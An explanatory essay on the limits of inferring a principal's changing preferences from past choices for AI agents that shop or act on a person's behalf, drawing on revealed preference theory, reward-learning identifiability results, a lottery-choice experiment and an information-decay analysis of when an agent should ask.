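# The limits of inferring a person's changing preferences from their choices, for AI agents that act on their behalf

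## Agents that act for a person, and what choices are meant to reveal

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on behalf of a person, called the principal. An agent that shops or bids for its principal has to estimate what the principal wants, mostly from past purchases and instructions. The principal's preferences may have changed since then.

Suppose Helen, who lives alone, has bought her food through a delivery app about once a week for two years. A household agent now fills the basket and pays for it every Thursday. One Tuesday she decides to give up beef, but she tells nobody and buys nothing on Wednesday. On Thursday the agent orders minced beef, as Helen herself did most weeks. The agent has read its data correctly, but Helen no longer wants beef. Her decision was an unobserved preference change, which is a change in what a person wants that has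 not yet shown in any choice or statement the agent can see.

Some products on sale in 2026 come close to Helen's agent. Instacart's grocery assistant, Clementine, assembles a ready-to-buy list from past orders when a customer types "shop my usuals", according to the company's *Meet Clementine* (2026). The delivery company Gopuff has an assistant that prepares a cart from the customer's habits before the customer asks for anything, and the customer can buy it with a single tap, as PYMNTS reported in *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (2026). Google's "Buy for Me" feature completes a purchase without a tap once the price and brand conditions that the user set are met, as Chen (2026) describes in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*. Helen's agent combines prediction like Gopuff's with automatic payment like Google's.

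The tap matters because it gives Helen a chance to take the beef out. Gopuff's co-founder told customers that the greatest friction left in commerce is their own thinking, deciding and remembering. An agent that removes this friction also removes occasions when a change of mind would have shown. People may accept that. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of agents as a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the effort of making them. On that view, Helen might gladly accept an unwanted pack of mince now and then if she never had to shop again. She would have more reason to object if the agent chose the wrong health insurance.

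### Preferences, utility and two baskets

Economists use "preference" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean a ranking. Helen prefers beef to lentils if she ranks beef higher when both are available on equal terms. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. Utilities of 200 for beef and 1 for lentils represent Helen's ranking as well as 2 and 1 do, because only the order matters in this basic use. Such numbers exist only if Helen can compare any two options (completeness) and her ranking is transitive, meaning that if she ranks beef above lentils and lentils above tofu, she also ranks beef above tofu.

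Nobody can observe how a person ranks goods, and the economist Paul Samuelson opened a 1938 article in *Economica* by complaining about this. Economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction in the mind. But if purchases are the only evidence of utility, it is circular to explain purchases by utility. The newer theory used the rates at which a consumer would willingly trade one good for another, and Samuelson pointed out that introspection gives no better access to those. He proposed starting from what people buy at known prices. In 1948 he described the method as comparing what different combinations of goods would have cost at the prices of the day, and inferring from the purchase which combination the buyer prefers. He added the condition "if there is such a consistent pattern", and much of the later theory consists of ways to check it.

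A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chose when other options were available. Take two baskets from Helen's past. Basket A holds three packs of beef and two bags of lentils, and basket B holds one pack of beef and six bags of lentils.

| | Beef, per pack | Lentils, per bag | Cost of A | Cost of B | Helen buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | $6 | $2 | $22 | $18 | A |
| June | $5 | $3 | $21 | $23 | B |
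| June, if beef had become dear | $9 | $2 | $31 | $21 | B |

In May Helen paid $22 for A when she could have bought B for $18, which revealed a preference for A over B. In June beef was cheaper and lentils were more expensive, yet she paid $23 for B when A would have cost $21. That purchase reveals the opposite preference, and no single ranking that puts one basket above the other can explain both purchases. In the last row, with beef at $9, A would have cost $10 more than Helen spent, so her purchase of B leaves open whether she still prefers A. A change in what a person buys therefore doesn't prove a change in what they want, and an agent that looked only at the contents of the baskets and ignored prices would mistake the last row for a change of taste.

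*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the general form, in which p is the list of prices at one purchase, x is the basket bought and y is some other basket. The buyer directly reveals a preference for x over y if p·x ≥ p·y, meaning that y would have cost no more than x. Samuelson's consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out revealing a preference for x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. Later versions also rule out contradictions that run through a chain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes the chain version exactly when there is a utility function that every one of the purchases maximises. Many other functions will usually fit the same purchases, and this causes problems for interpreting other kinds of choices too.

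Helen's June purchase fails the test, but the test can't identify the reason. Her taste may have changed, or she may have misread a price or had a vegetarian friend to stay. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that studies of household spending often reject the hypothesis that a household shops like one consistent person. Economists responded with models in which household members have separate preferences and bargain with each other. An agent that learns from a family's orders may therefore be learning the outcome of bargaining among two adults and a child rather than one person's preferences.

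Studying food spending by itself requires a less obvious assumption, which economists call "weak separability". The rate at which Helen would swap lentils for beef must not depend on how much she has of anything other than groceries. If her office opens a canteen that serves steak, she may want less beef at home even though she likes it as much as before. An agent that sees only her groceries could mistake this for a change in her tastes.

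### What people say, and what an agent has to go on

A stated preference is one that a person puts into words, in a survey answer or in a prompt. Economists have tended to distrust stated preferences. *The limits of knowledge in economics* (2014), an essay on an economics blog, describes the profession as more interested in what people do than in what they say they will do. The distrust comes partly from Samuelson's doubt about introspection and partly from the fact that people can state a preference without having to act on it. A shopper can tell a survey that she always buys free-range eggs without having to pay their higher price.

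Choices, too, are limited evidence of what a person prefers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people actually face, which leaves out emergencies and other rare situations. People also choose things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. And choices can be slower than words to show a change. Helen's purchases cannot reflect Tuesday's decision until she next buys something, whereas she could have typed it in one sentence on Tuesday night.

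An agent in 2026 has both kinds of evidence, and a mixture of the two, so it does not have to pick a side in this dispute.

Instructions are the most direct way for a person to tell an agent what they want. Clementine has a "preference center" in which a customer can choose vegetarian or nut-free once, and the assistant then applies the setting everywhere. This stated preference applies until someone remembers to change it. Instructions also leave gaps. Gabriel separates doing what a person instructs from doing what the person intends. The instruction "restock the freezer" still covers beef, even though the person has not intended to include it since Tuesday. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract. Nobody can specify in advance what an agent should choose from every possible set of options, just as nobody can draft a contract that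 provides for every contingency.

Choice history fills some of the gaps. Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) describes how the Cart Assistant in Uber Eats uses past orders to turn a typed list or a photo of a handwritten one into a basket, so that "milk" becomes the milk the user usually buys. But once an assistant proposes baskets, the history starts to include purchases it suggested. Instacart reports that orders placed with its assistant, Clementine, include more items than its typical basket. The assistant may be good at finding what households want, or it may be good at selling. An item that a customer didn't remove from a proposed basket is weaker evidence of her taste than one she looked for herself.

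Stored memory of conversations mixes what users state with what the system infers. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as dietary preferences, from information that the system draws from past chats. If a user once said they like Thai food, that may affect a later lunch suggestion, even though they didn't say it as an instruction about lunch. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, argues that this sort of memory log records what a system took people to mean more than what they said. Users can inspect and correct ChatGPT's summary of them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which helps if they think to look.

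Memory has improved, but a system that has stored a preference may still not act on it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for "preference adherence" as 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI also wants memory to stay current, so that a birthday party planned for next Saturday, for example, is treated as over once Sunday comes. That update is easy because it requires only the date, but the system can't learn of Helen's decision about beef that way.

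### From choices to numbers

The consistency test gives a yes or a no. An agent that has to fill a basket needs something more forgiving, because real people do not choose the same thing every time, and it needs to know how strongly the evidence leans. The standard tool is the logit rule, also called the Bradley–Terry model when the data are comparisons between pairs. For two options A and B with utilities U(A) and U(B), it gives the probability of choosing A as

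P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)])).

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the version for any number of options, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. When β is zero the choices are random, and as it grows they approach perfect consistency with the person's preferences. The older theory only ranks the options, while these utilities also represent how strongly the person prefers one option to another.

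To estimate utilities, the agent applies the rule in reverse. Suppose Helen makes a chilli every week, and in 100 orders she bought beef for it 80 times and lentils 20 times, at prices close enough to ignore. With β set to 1, the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. Only the gap has meaning, so the agent can put lentils at 0 and beef at 1.39. Suppose that in other weeks she chose between lentils and tofu, and took lentils three times out of four. That gap is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Beef is then about 2.5 above tofu, so the rule predicts that Helen would choose beef over tofu 92% of the time. The method is useful because it can predict choices like this one, which she has never faced.

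Suppose that on Tuesday Helen takes the shopping back and buys lentils. The count becomes 80 to 21, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.34 and the predicted chance of beef from 80% to 79%. If the agent gives every order equal weight, she would have to buy lentils 60 times in a row, which would take more than a year, before it rated the two as equal. If a designer gives recent orders more weight, the agent catches up sooner but also overreacts to the week when the shop ran out of mince.

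The agent adjusts slowly because the rule in this form assumes that Helen's utilities are fixed and that every departure from them is random noise, so it treats a lentil order as a passing mood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a utility number alone leaves out most of what moved them. Researchers have extended the rule to other kinds of evidence, including direct comparisons between options and sentences, so an agent can use "I've gone off beef" as data, but only if somebody says it.

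### Four readings of a hard limit

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind ever has the knowledge needed to coordinate an economy. The case of Helen's beef suggests a similar claim about one person and one agent, that there is a hard limit on how well any agent can know what its principal wants now. This claim can be read in at least four ways.

- The evidence is missing: the person has a definite new preference, and nothing the agent can observe reflects it yet. A colleague brings you coffee with milk, as always, on the morning after you gave up dairy.
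- There is no settled preference yet to find, because the person will form one only while considering or experiencing the options. Asked on Monday what you want to eat at a restaurant on Saturday, you may have no answer until you have read the menu.
- There is no agreed rule for which preference counts when a person has had more than one. On Sunday you ask your flatmate to hide the biscuits and refuse all appeals, and on Wednesday you ask for them back.
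- The choice only counts if the person makes it, however well someone else could predict it. Your sister may know word for word how you would apologise to a friend, but if she sends the message without you, you have not apologised.

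## Why choices do not settle even a fixed preference

If Helen had never stopped liking beef, her agent would have two years of orders from someone whose preference never changed. This is about the easiest case the agent could face, but it could still get her preference wrong, and some of its errors would remain however many more orders it saw.

### What the person believed

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Belief matters just as much when nobody is mistaken. A diner who wants a vegetarian dish orders falafel only because she believes it is vegetarian. If she believed otherwise, she would order something else, even though her preference was the same.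 Her order reflects both a preference and a belief, and an observer needs to know one to infer the other.

Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference theory in 1977, and *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. In Hausman's view, economists had a fair concern about whether economics is testable, but wrongly concluded from it that economics must never refer to subjective states.

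The theory's defenders mean something else by "preference". Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish two views in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a redescription of what people do. Mentalists, including Dietrich and List, hold that it is real but not directly observable, like an electron. For a behaviourist, "Helen prefers beef" is shorthand for a pattern in her orders, so there is no further fact about her to get wrong. Beck says this view appeals to economists because they have mostly choice data and need not infer mental states from it, and because they can apply one theory to people who decide in very different ways.

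Thoma adds the example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. One consistent ranking can cover both days only if the economist treats "tea before an important meeting" as a different option from tea on a quiet day. Thoma doubts that desires, as everyday psychology understands them, are that finely divided. Beck replies that one can treat preferences as mental states, defined by what they cause, and still keep the advantages that behaviourists claim. A safer inference is also of little use if the predictions then fail because information about beliefs is missing.

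The behaviourist definition suits Sam's agent less well than it may suit an economist who wants to summarise demand, because the agent has to decide whether to put wasabi on her plate again. Dividing the options more finely also leaves an agent with fewer past choices as evidence about each one.

The same choice can fit opposite preferences, depending on what the person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens could beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have concluded that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is rational in either case, though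 the two aims are exact opposites in this hand.

### The planner and the reward

People also forget, give in to temptation and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann include all of this, along with false beliefs, in a "planner" that turns what a person wants into what the person does. Their model has three parts.

- The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the person wants it.
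- The policy, π, is the full list of what the person does in each situation.
- The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair of planner and reward fits the person if p(R) = π.

They then make the agent's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy. The agent can predict everything the person will ever do, so it would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

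Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always returns π. This planner fits the person's behaviour whatever R is, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Consider Martin, who buys tea at the station every morning and has never bought coffee there. Three explanations fit him perfectly.

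| What Martin wants | How he chooses | What he buys | What an agent should buy him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea scores 1, coffee 0 | Takes the highest score | Tea | Tea |
| Tea scores −1, coffee 0 | Takes the lowest score | Tea | Coffee |
| Everything scores 0 | Follows habit, whatever the scores | Tea | Whatever is cheapest |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs of this kind degenerate. The top row looks sensible for tea, but the general version gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does in every situation and 0 to everything else. If Martin leaves his umbrella on the train, then leaving it there was what he wanted. On this account he never makes a mistake, in the bottom row he has nothing to be mistaken about, and in the middle row he does nothing else. (He might also find tea and coffee on a par, neither better nor equal, and his habit would still look like a preference.)

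How much could an agent lose by this ignorance? The usual measure is regret, the difference between the value of the best policy for a reward function and the value of the policy that the agent follows. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

Whatever policy the agent follows, its loss under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half the largest possible loss. This is because for every reward function R the agent must also allow for −R, and whatever it gains under one it loses under the other. Suppose tea is worth 1 to Martin and coffee −1, or the reverse, and the agent cannot tell which. Bringing the wrong drink loses 2 per cup compared with bringing the right one. An agent that always brings tea could lose the full 2 per cup. One that alternates between tea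 and coffee loses 1 per cup on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists constantly face this sort of problem, since endless theories fit any finite set of observations, and they usually prefer the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach, measuring the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

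If a planner and reward fit Martin, applying the planner to the reward produces his policy. That step takes only one short instruction, so no pair that fits him can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it with a few more lines of code. These pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, so an agent that looks for the simplest explanation may well settle on one of them.

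Choosing the simplest account also fails to distinguish a want from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of every reward in the correct account of Martin and have the planner reverse the signs before it acts, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct account is a single character.

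The last step in the argument is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They hold that the account a sensible person would give of Martin is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must also record which of his actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of those people has to class this effect as a bias and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. But the sensible account, even if it is long, may still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if it describes how the behaviour really comes about. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this step, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't determine whether Martin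 likes tea.

A designer could explicitly exclude the three pairs, but similar pairs would remain, such as one in which Martin acts from habit on weekdays and chooses perfectly at weekends.

### What stays open when the planner is known

An agent with the right planner, such as the logit rule from the previous section, can rule out that Martin hates tea, but some ambiguity about his preferences remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would produce the same data, however much data the agent collected. This ambiguity does no harm if all of those reward functions lead to the same action. For example, an agent that only needs to buy Martin his usual drink doesn't have to know how much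 he enjoys it.

Different preferences can lead to the same choices until the surroundings change. Say Martin now orders Assam tea online, and the shop sends Assam nine times in ten and substitutes Earl Grey the tenth time. His decision to order depends only on the average, 0.9 × (value of Assam) + 0.1 × (value of Earl Grey). If both teas are worth 1 to him, the average is 1. If Assam is worth 1.2 and he dislikes Earl Grey at −0.8, the average is also 1. No number of orders from this shop can distinguish the two cases, but while the shop stays as it is, the same choice is best in both. Then supplies run short and the shop starts substituting half the time. The average is still 1 in the first case but falls to 0.2 in the second, where a corner shop with a tea worth 0.5 becomes the better choice. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when actions have different consequences in the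 new surroundings, choices made in the old ones can leave the inferred reward essentially unconstrained.

Choices made in other surroundings can help, such as what Martin does when he passes a café that sells only Earl Grey. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining two sources of data with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, although most of the sources they examined had similar blind spots.

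A related problem is that choices may not show when a person receives a reward. Suppose a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as a reward now. Buying tea and then drinking it is worth 0.9 to Martin whether he gets 0 for buying and 1 for drinking, 0.9 for buying and 0 for drinking, or 900 for buying and −999 for drinking. With a matching penalty for leaving the tea in the cupboard, all three pairs of rewards produce the same behaviour. But an agent that used the last pair with a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 would value the tea at about −9 and stop buying it.

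Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this fragility is general. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) Under each of the three standard models of choice, even the smallest error about the discount rate, or about what actions lead to, can leave the agent with a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases, so an agent whose discount rate is slightly wrong may still do perfectly well, but it has no guarantee. Few designers would let their agent consider 900 and −999, and they would be right, but Martin's choices don't rule those numbers out.

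### The reply from shared assumptions

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Nobody who watches Martin at the station, for example, wonders whether he hates tea. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions "normative" and argue that nobody could have learned them by observing behaviour alone. Their theorem does not show how many such assumptions an agent would need, and a few modest ones may be enough.

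Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show that assuming a person likes money equally well however a coin lands can help us infer both her mistaken beliefs and her other preferences. In their example, a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She can bet on heads, which pays a dollar with probability 0.55 if heads comes up, or on tails, which pays a dollar with probability 0.45 if tails comes up. She bets on tails. Under the assumption about money, she must believe, wrongly, that tails is more likely. Suppose she also asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and asks for the reverse after six tails. Once we know about her mistake, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she assigns them to the side she thinks more likely. An observer who assumed she made no mistakes would have to conclude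 that she likes betting on change, and could not infer which berries she prefers.

Köszegi and Rabin also point out that orthodox economics relies on the same kind of assumption. A person who always chooses cake over a painful death might, as far as her choices show, be happier with the death if somebody imposed it on her. Economists rightly ignore this possibility, but no choice data rules it out. A household agent relies on a milder form of the same assumption, because Helen chose most of her past orders herself and now gets her groceries without choosing.

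*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) turns such assumptions into a program that infers wants, false beliefs and impatience together. Its input is the path a simulated diner takes around a small map of restaurants. In one test, the diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The program accounts for the possibility that he sets out for the café and gives in when he passes the doughnut shop. It estimates a 0.59 probability that he really prefers the café, whereas simply counting his visits would suggest he prefers doughnuts. When 120 people rated explanations of similar walks, they also gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation or the effort to avoid it.

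That is a large improvement on "any reward fits any behaviour", but 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss. Evans and colleagues found that a few actions often fit several plausible human explanations. A diner who takes the long way round to the café may be avoiding the doughnuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop he didn't know was closed. More observations would help distinguish between such explanations, and other evidence might too, such as how long he hesitated at the corner.

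The accuracy of the assumptions also matters. Skalse and Abate cite simulations by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors about what people wanted, and a better model reduced them. So the theorem seems to leave room for inferring preferences from choices, as long as the agent adds assumptions to the data. This is harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument.

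### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how well a current AI agent predicts choices of this kind. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with small cash prizes. While looking at these choices, the subjects wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then chose from 13 new, similar pairs. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, saw a subject's first 13 choices, and another saw only the written instructions. Both predicted the new choices, and the subjects' bonuses could depend on the result.

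| What the prediction used | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Prompt and choices together | 72% |
| An economist's expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Random guessing would get 50%. Claude reached the 65% in the top row using general assumptions about people, which it presumably learned from human writing. The 13 choices added nine points and the prompt added six. Two carefully selected choices were enough to match the prompt.

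The prompts did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When Ellis and Huang used the prompts to predict choices the same subjects had made minutes earlier, only 70% of the predictions were right. Claude wrote a better description from the same 13 choices, and an agent that used it predicted 73% of the new choices correctly.

Giving Claude both the prompt and the choices didn't help, because when the two pointed to different lotteries, it followed the prompt 66% of the time, even though the choices were the better guide. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the choices in 60% of the same conflicts. The subjects also couldn't reliably tell which source would serve them better. When asked to hand over either their choices or their prompt, 56% picked the one that produced the better agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.133).

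Sessions averaged just under half an hour, which left little time for anyone's attitude to risk to change, so preferences were about as stable as an experiment can make them. The agent given the subjects' choices still got about a quarter of decisions wrong. Some of these errors may reflect inconsistency in the subjects, who might not have made the same choices again. Ellis and Huang never gave anyone the same pair of lotteries twice, so they have no direct measure of how often subjects would repeat a choice.

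One question offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Another divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of $3 or a 20% chance of $4. Expected-utility theory requires the same ranking in both, yet people often take the certain $3 and then the 20% chance of $4. Three quarters of the subjects showed at least one reversal of this general type. The more reversals a subject showed, the worse both the agent with the choices and the agent with the prompt did, and the agent with the prompt declined more. For subjects with no reversals, the two agents were almost level, at about 78% and 77%. For subjects with all four reversals that the design could detect, the agent with the choices got 67% and the one with the prompt got 61%.

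A reversal is poor evidence that someone is inconsistent, though. A person who values certainty for its own sake could make both choices every day for years without changing her mind. The agent with the choices was right 99% of the time on the two easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, but only 69% of the time on the hard pairs, where the lotteries were close in value. Many subjects may have been nearly indifferent on the hard pairs, in which case even perfect knowledge of their preferences would not have predicted every choice. The agent and the economist's model got almost the same score by different methods, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that 13 choices are too few.

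Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly because they avoid some well-known causes of gaps between what people say and what they do, such as the wish to look good. Grocery shopping involves those causes, as well as habits and other people's tastes. But Helen's agent has about a hundred orders to learn from, and she may find it easy to choose between beef and lentils. When she likes the options about equally, the agent should expect to be wrong fairly often even if her preferences never change, so one surprising order is weak evidence that they have.

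## What an agent knows after a change that no choice has shown

Helen's agent may not see even one surprising order, because it does the shopping now and months can pass without her choosing anything herself. How much it still knows about her taste by then depends on how tastes change, and a little probability theory is enough to calculate it.

### A preference as a hidden state

The usual model treats Helen's preference as a hidden state, which changes over time and which an observer sees only through its effects, in this case her orders. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) models the users of AI assistants this way. A user's preferences stay constant until a life event, such as a promotion, changes some of them. The assistant sees the conversations but not the preferences.

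Write X_t for Helen's preference in month t. Suppose she last chose for herself in month s, and call everything the agent had seen by then H. It is now a later month, t. If her old orders bear on her present preference only through what she preferred in month s, then

I(X_t; H) ≤ I(X_s; H).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. In plain words, the agent can't learn more from old observations about what Helen wants today than it could learn from them about what she wanted at the time.

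This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, and it holds whatever the agent does with H. A larger model may extract more information from Helen's orders than a smaller one, but no model can extract more than the orders contain. The condition about month s matters. If Helen has been eating slightly less meat every year, her old orders also show a trend that helps predict what she wants today. A designer can usually handle this by including the trend in the hidden state.

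Sun and Cyr (2018), in *Information Aging through Queues*, used the inequality to define how fresh a piece of data is. They proved that if the state changes by the same rules in every period, the last observation's information about the current state never increases as the observation ages. They were writing about sensors, and noted that a car's location goes out of date much faster than its engine temperature. Similarly, an agent has more reason to trust a year-old order for dishwasher tablets than one for a novel.

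### Beef or lentils, month by month

Suppose Helen prefers either beef or lentils, and each month there is a probability p that her preference flips. Her preference after n months is the same as at the start if it has flipped an even number of times. Each month multiplies the distance between the chance of "same" and one half by (1 − 2p), so

P(same after n months) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2.

If the agent started with no idea which of the two options she preferred and then learned it for certain, it had one bit of information about her preference. Sun and Cyr give the amount left after n months as 1 − h(e), where e is the chance that her preference now differs from the one the agent learned, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With p at 5%, the figures are as follows.

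| Months without a choice | Chance that the preference is the same | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.21 |
| 12 | 64% | 0.06 |
| 24 | 54% | 0.005 |

The agent loses information much faster than it loses accuracy. After a year, guessing beef would still be right about 64% of the time, but a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the old orders are nearly useless. The agent's best guess never changes in this example, but its confidence should fall. An agent that doesn't track time will order beef in month 12 as confidently as in month 1.

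Old orders can lose their value as evidence without leaving the agent uncertain. Suppose that 5% of beef eaters give up beef each month and none of them goes back. After 14 months the chance that Helen still eats it is 49%, so the agent should switch its guess to lentils, even though only time has passed. After five years the chance is below 5%. The agent is then nearly sure what she wants, but this certainty comes almost entirely from what it knows about people in general rather than from her old orders.

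### When preferences come in degrees

Most changes of taste are less abrupt than Helen's decision about beef. Her 100 chilli orders, 80 with beef and 20 with lentils, put the gap in utility between the two at 1.39. Ordinary sampling error gives that estimate a variance of 1/(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.0625. If the true gap takes a small random step every month, and the steps have variance q, then the agent's uncertainty grows by q per month until it observes something:

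variance after n months = 0.0625 + nq.

If q is 0.1, the variance reaches about 1.26 after a year. The best estimate of the gap is still 1.39, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that Helen now prefers lentils has risen from almost zero to about 11%.

With a larger variance, the agent should also revise its estimate more when it gets new evidence. Suppose Helen rates the two dishes, which measures the gap between them with an error variance of 0.5. The weight the agent should give her rating is the variance of its own estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the rating's error variance. This weight is 11% straight after the 100 orders and 72% after a year without new evidence. The agent that assumed fixed utilities needed 60 lentil orders in a row before it rated the dishes as equal. An agent that lets its uncertainty grow can move most of the way to the new value after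 one such rating, though a single order is noisier and would move it less.

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, build these two steps into a learning algorithm. In their version the hidden value also drifts back towards a long-run average, so the variance levels off instead of growing for ever. Sun and Cyr's formula for a value of this kind, −½ log₂(1 − a^(2n)), gives results much like those for the two-option case. If the value keeps a fraction a = 0.9 of its distance from the average each month, the last exact reading gives about 0.24 bits of information about the current value after six months and 0.06 after twelve.

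### When to ask

The agent could simply ask Helen. Suppose that a wrong pack of mince costs her $10, counting the trouble as well as the price, and that answering a question costs her $2 worth of attention. Suppose too that she knows the answer and gives it truthfully. For a single monthly order, the agent should ask if

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the question.

With these costs, the agent should ask once the chance of error passes 20%. After four months the chance is 17% and the expected loss is $1.72, so it should order without asking. After five months the chance is 20.5% and the expected loss is $2.05, so it should ask. In general, if a mistake costs L and a question costs c, the agent should ask once n exceeds ln(1 − 2c/L) / ln(1 − 2p), which is 4.85 here.

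If the mistake cost $4 or less, the agent should never ask, because with two options its chance of error is never more than one half. If the agent were renewing Helen's health insurance and a mistake cost $500, it should ask every time.

This rule counts only the next order, but Helen's answer would also help with later orders. The table below shows the average monthly cost if the agent asks at regular intervals and relies on her last answer in between.

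| Agent asks every | Questions | Mistakes | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 months | $1.00 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| 3 months | $0.67 | $0.48 | $1.15 |
| 5 months | $0.40 | $0.90 | $1.30 |
| 12 months | $0.17 | $2.01 | $2.18 |

Asking every three months costs the least, so an agent that follows the rule for a single order waits too long. Under the best schedule, the agent asks as soon as the expected loss on the next order is higher than the schedule's average monthly cost, which is $1.15. The expected loss is $0.95 in month 2 and about $1.36 in month 3, so the agent asks in month 3.

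Sun and Cyr proved a similar result for samples that are free but take time to arrive. The best policy waits to take a new sample until the information in the last one has fallen to a threshold, which equals the best long-run average that any policy can achieve. Waiting can be better than sampling right away, even when samples are free. This suggests that a household agent may not need to question its user every week.

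### Learning while the target moves

So far the agent has seen nothing between questions. Even if Helen rated every meal, the problem would not disappear completely.

The standard setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each of T rounds a learner picks one of K options and sees how good that option was, with some noise, but learns nothing about the others. Its regret is the total amount by which it falls short of an oracle that always picks the best option of the moment. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the average value of each option change at any time and in any way, provided that the total change stays within a budget V_T. (To measure it, take the largest change in any option's average from one round to the next, and add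 these up over all the rounds.) They proved that for every learning policy,

worst-case regret ≥ C (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K, V_T or T. The theorem assumes that each reward is either 0 or 1, that there are at least two options, and that V_T lies between 1/K and T/K.

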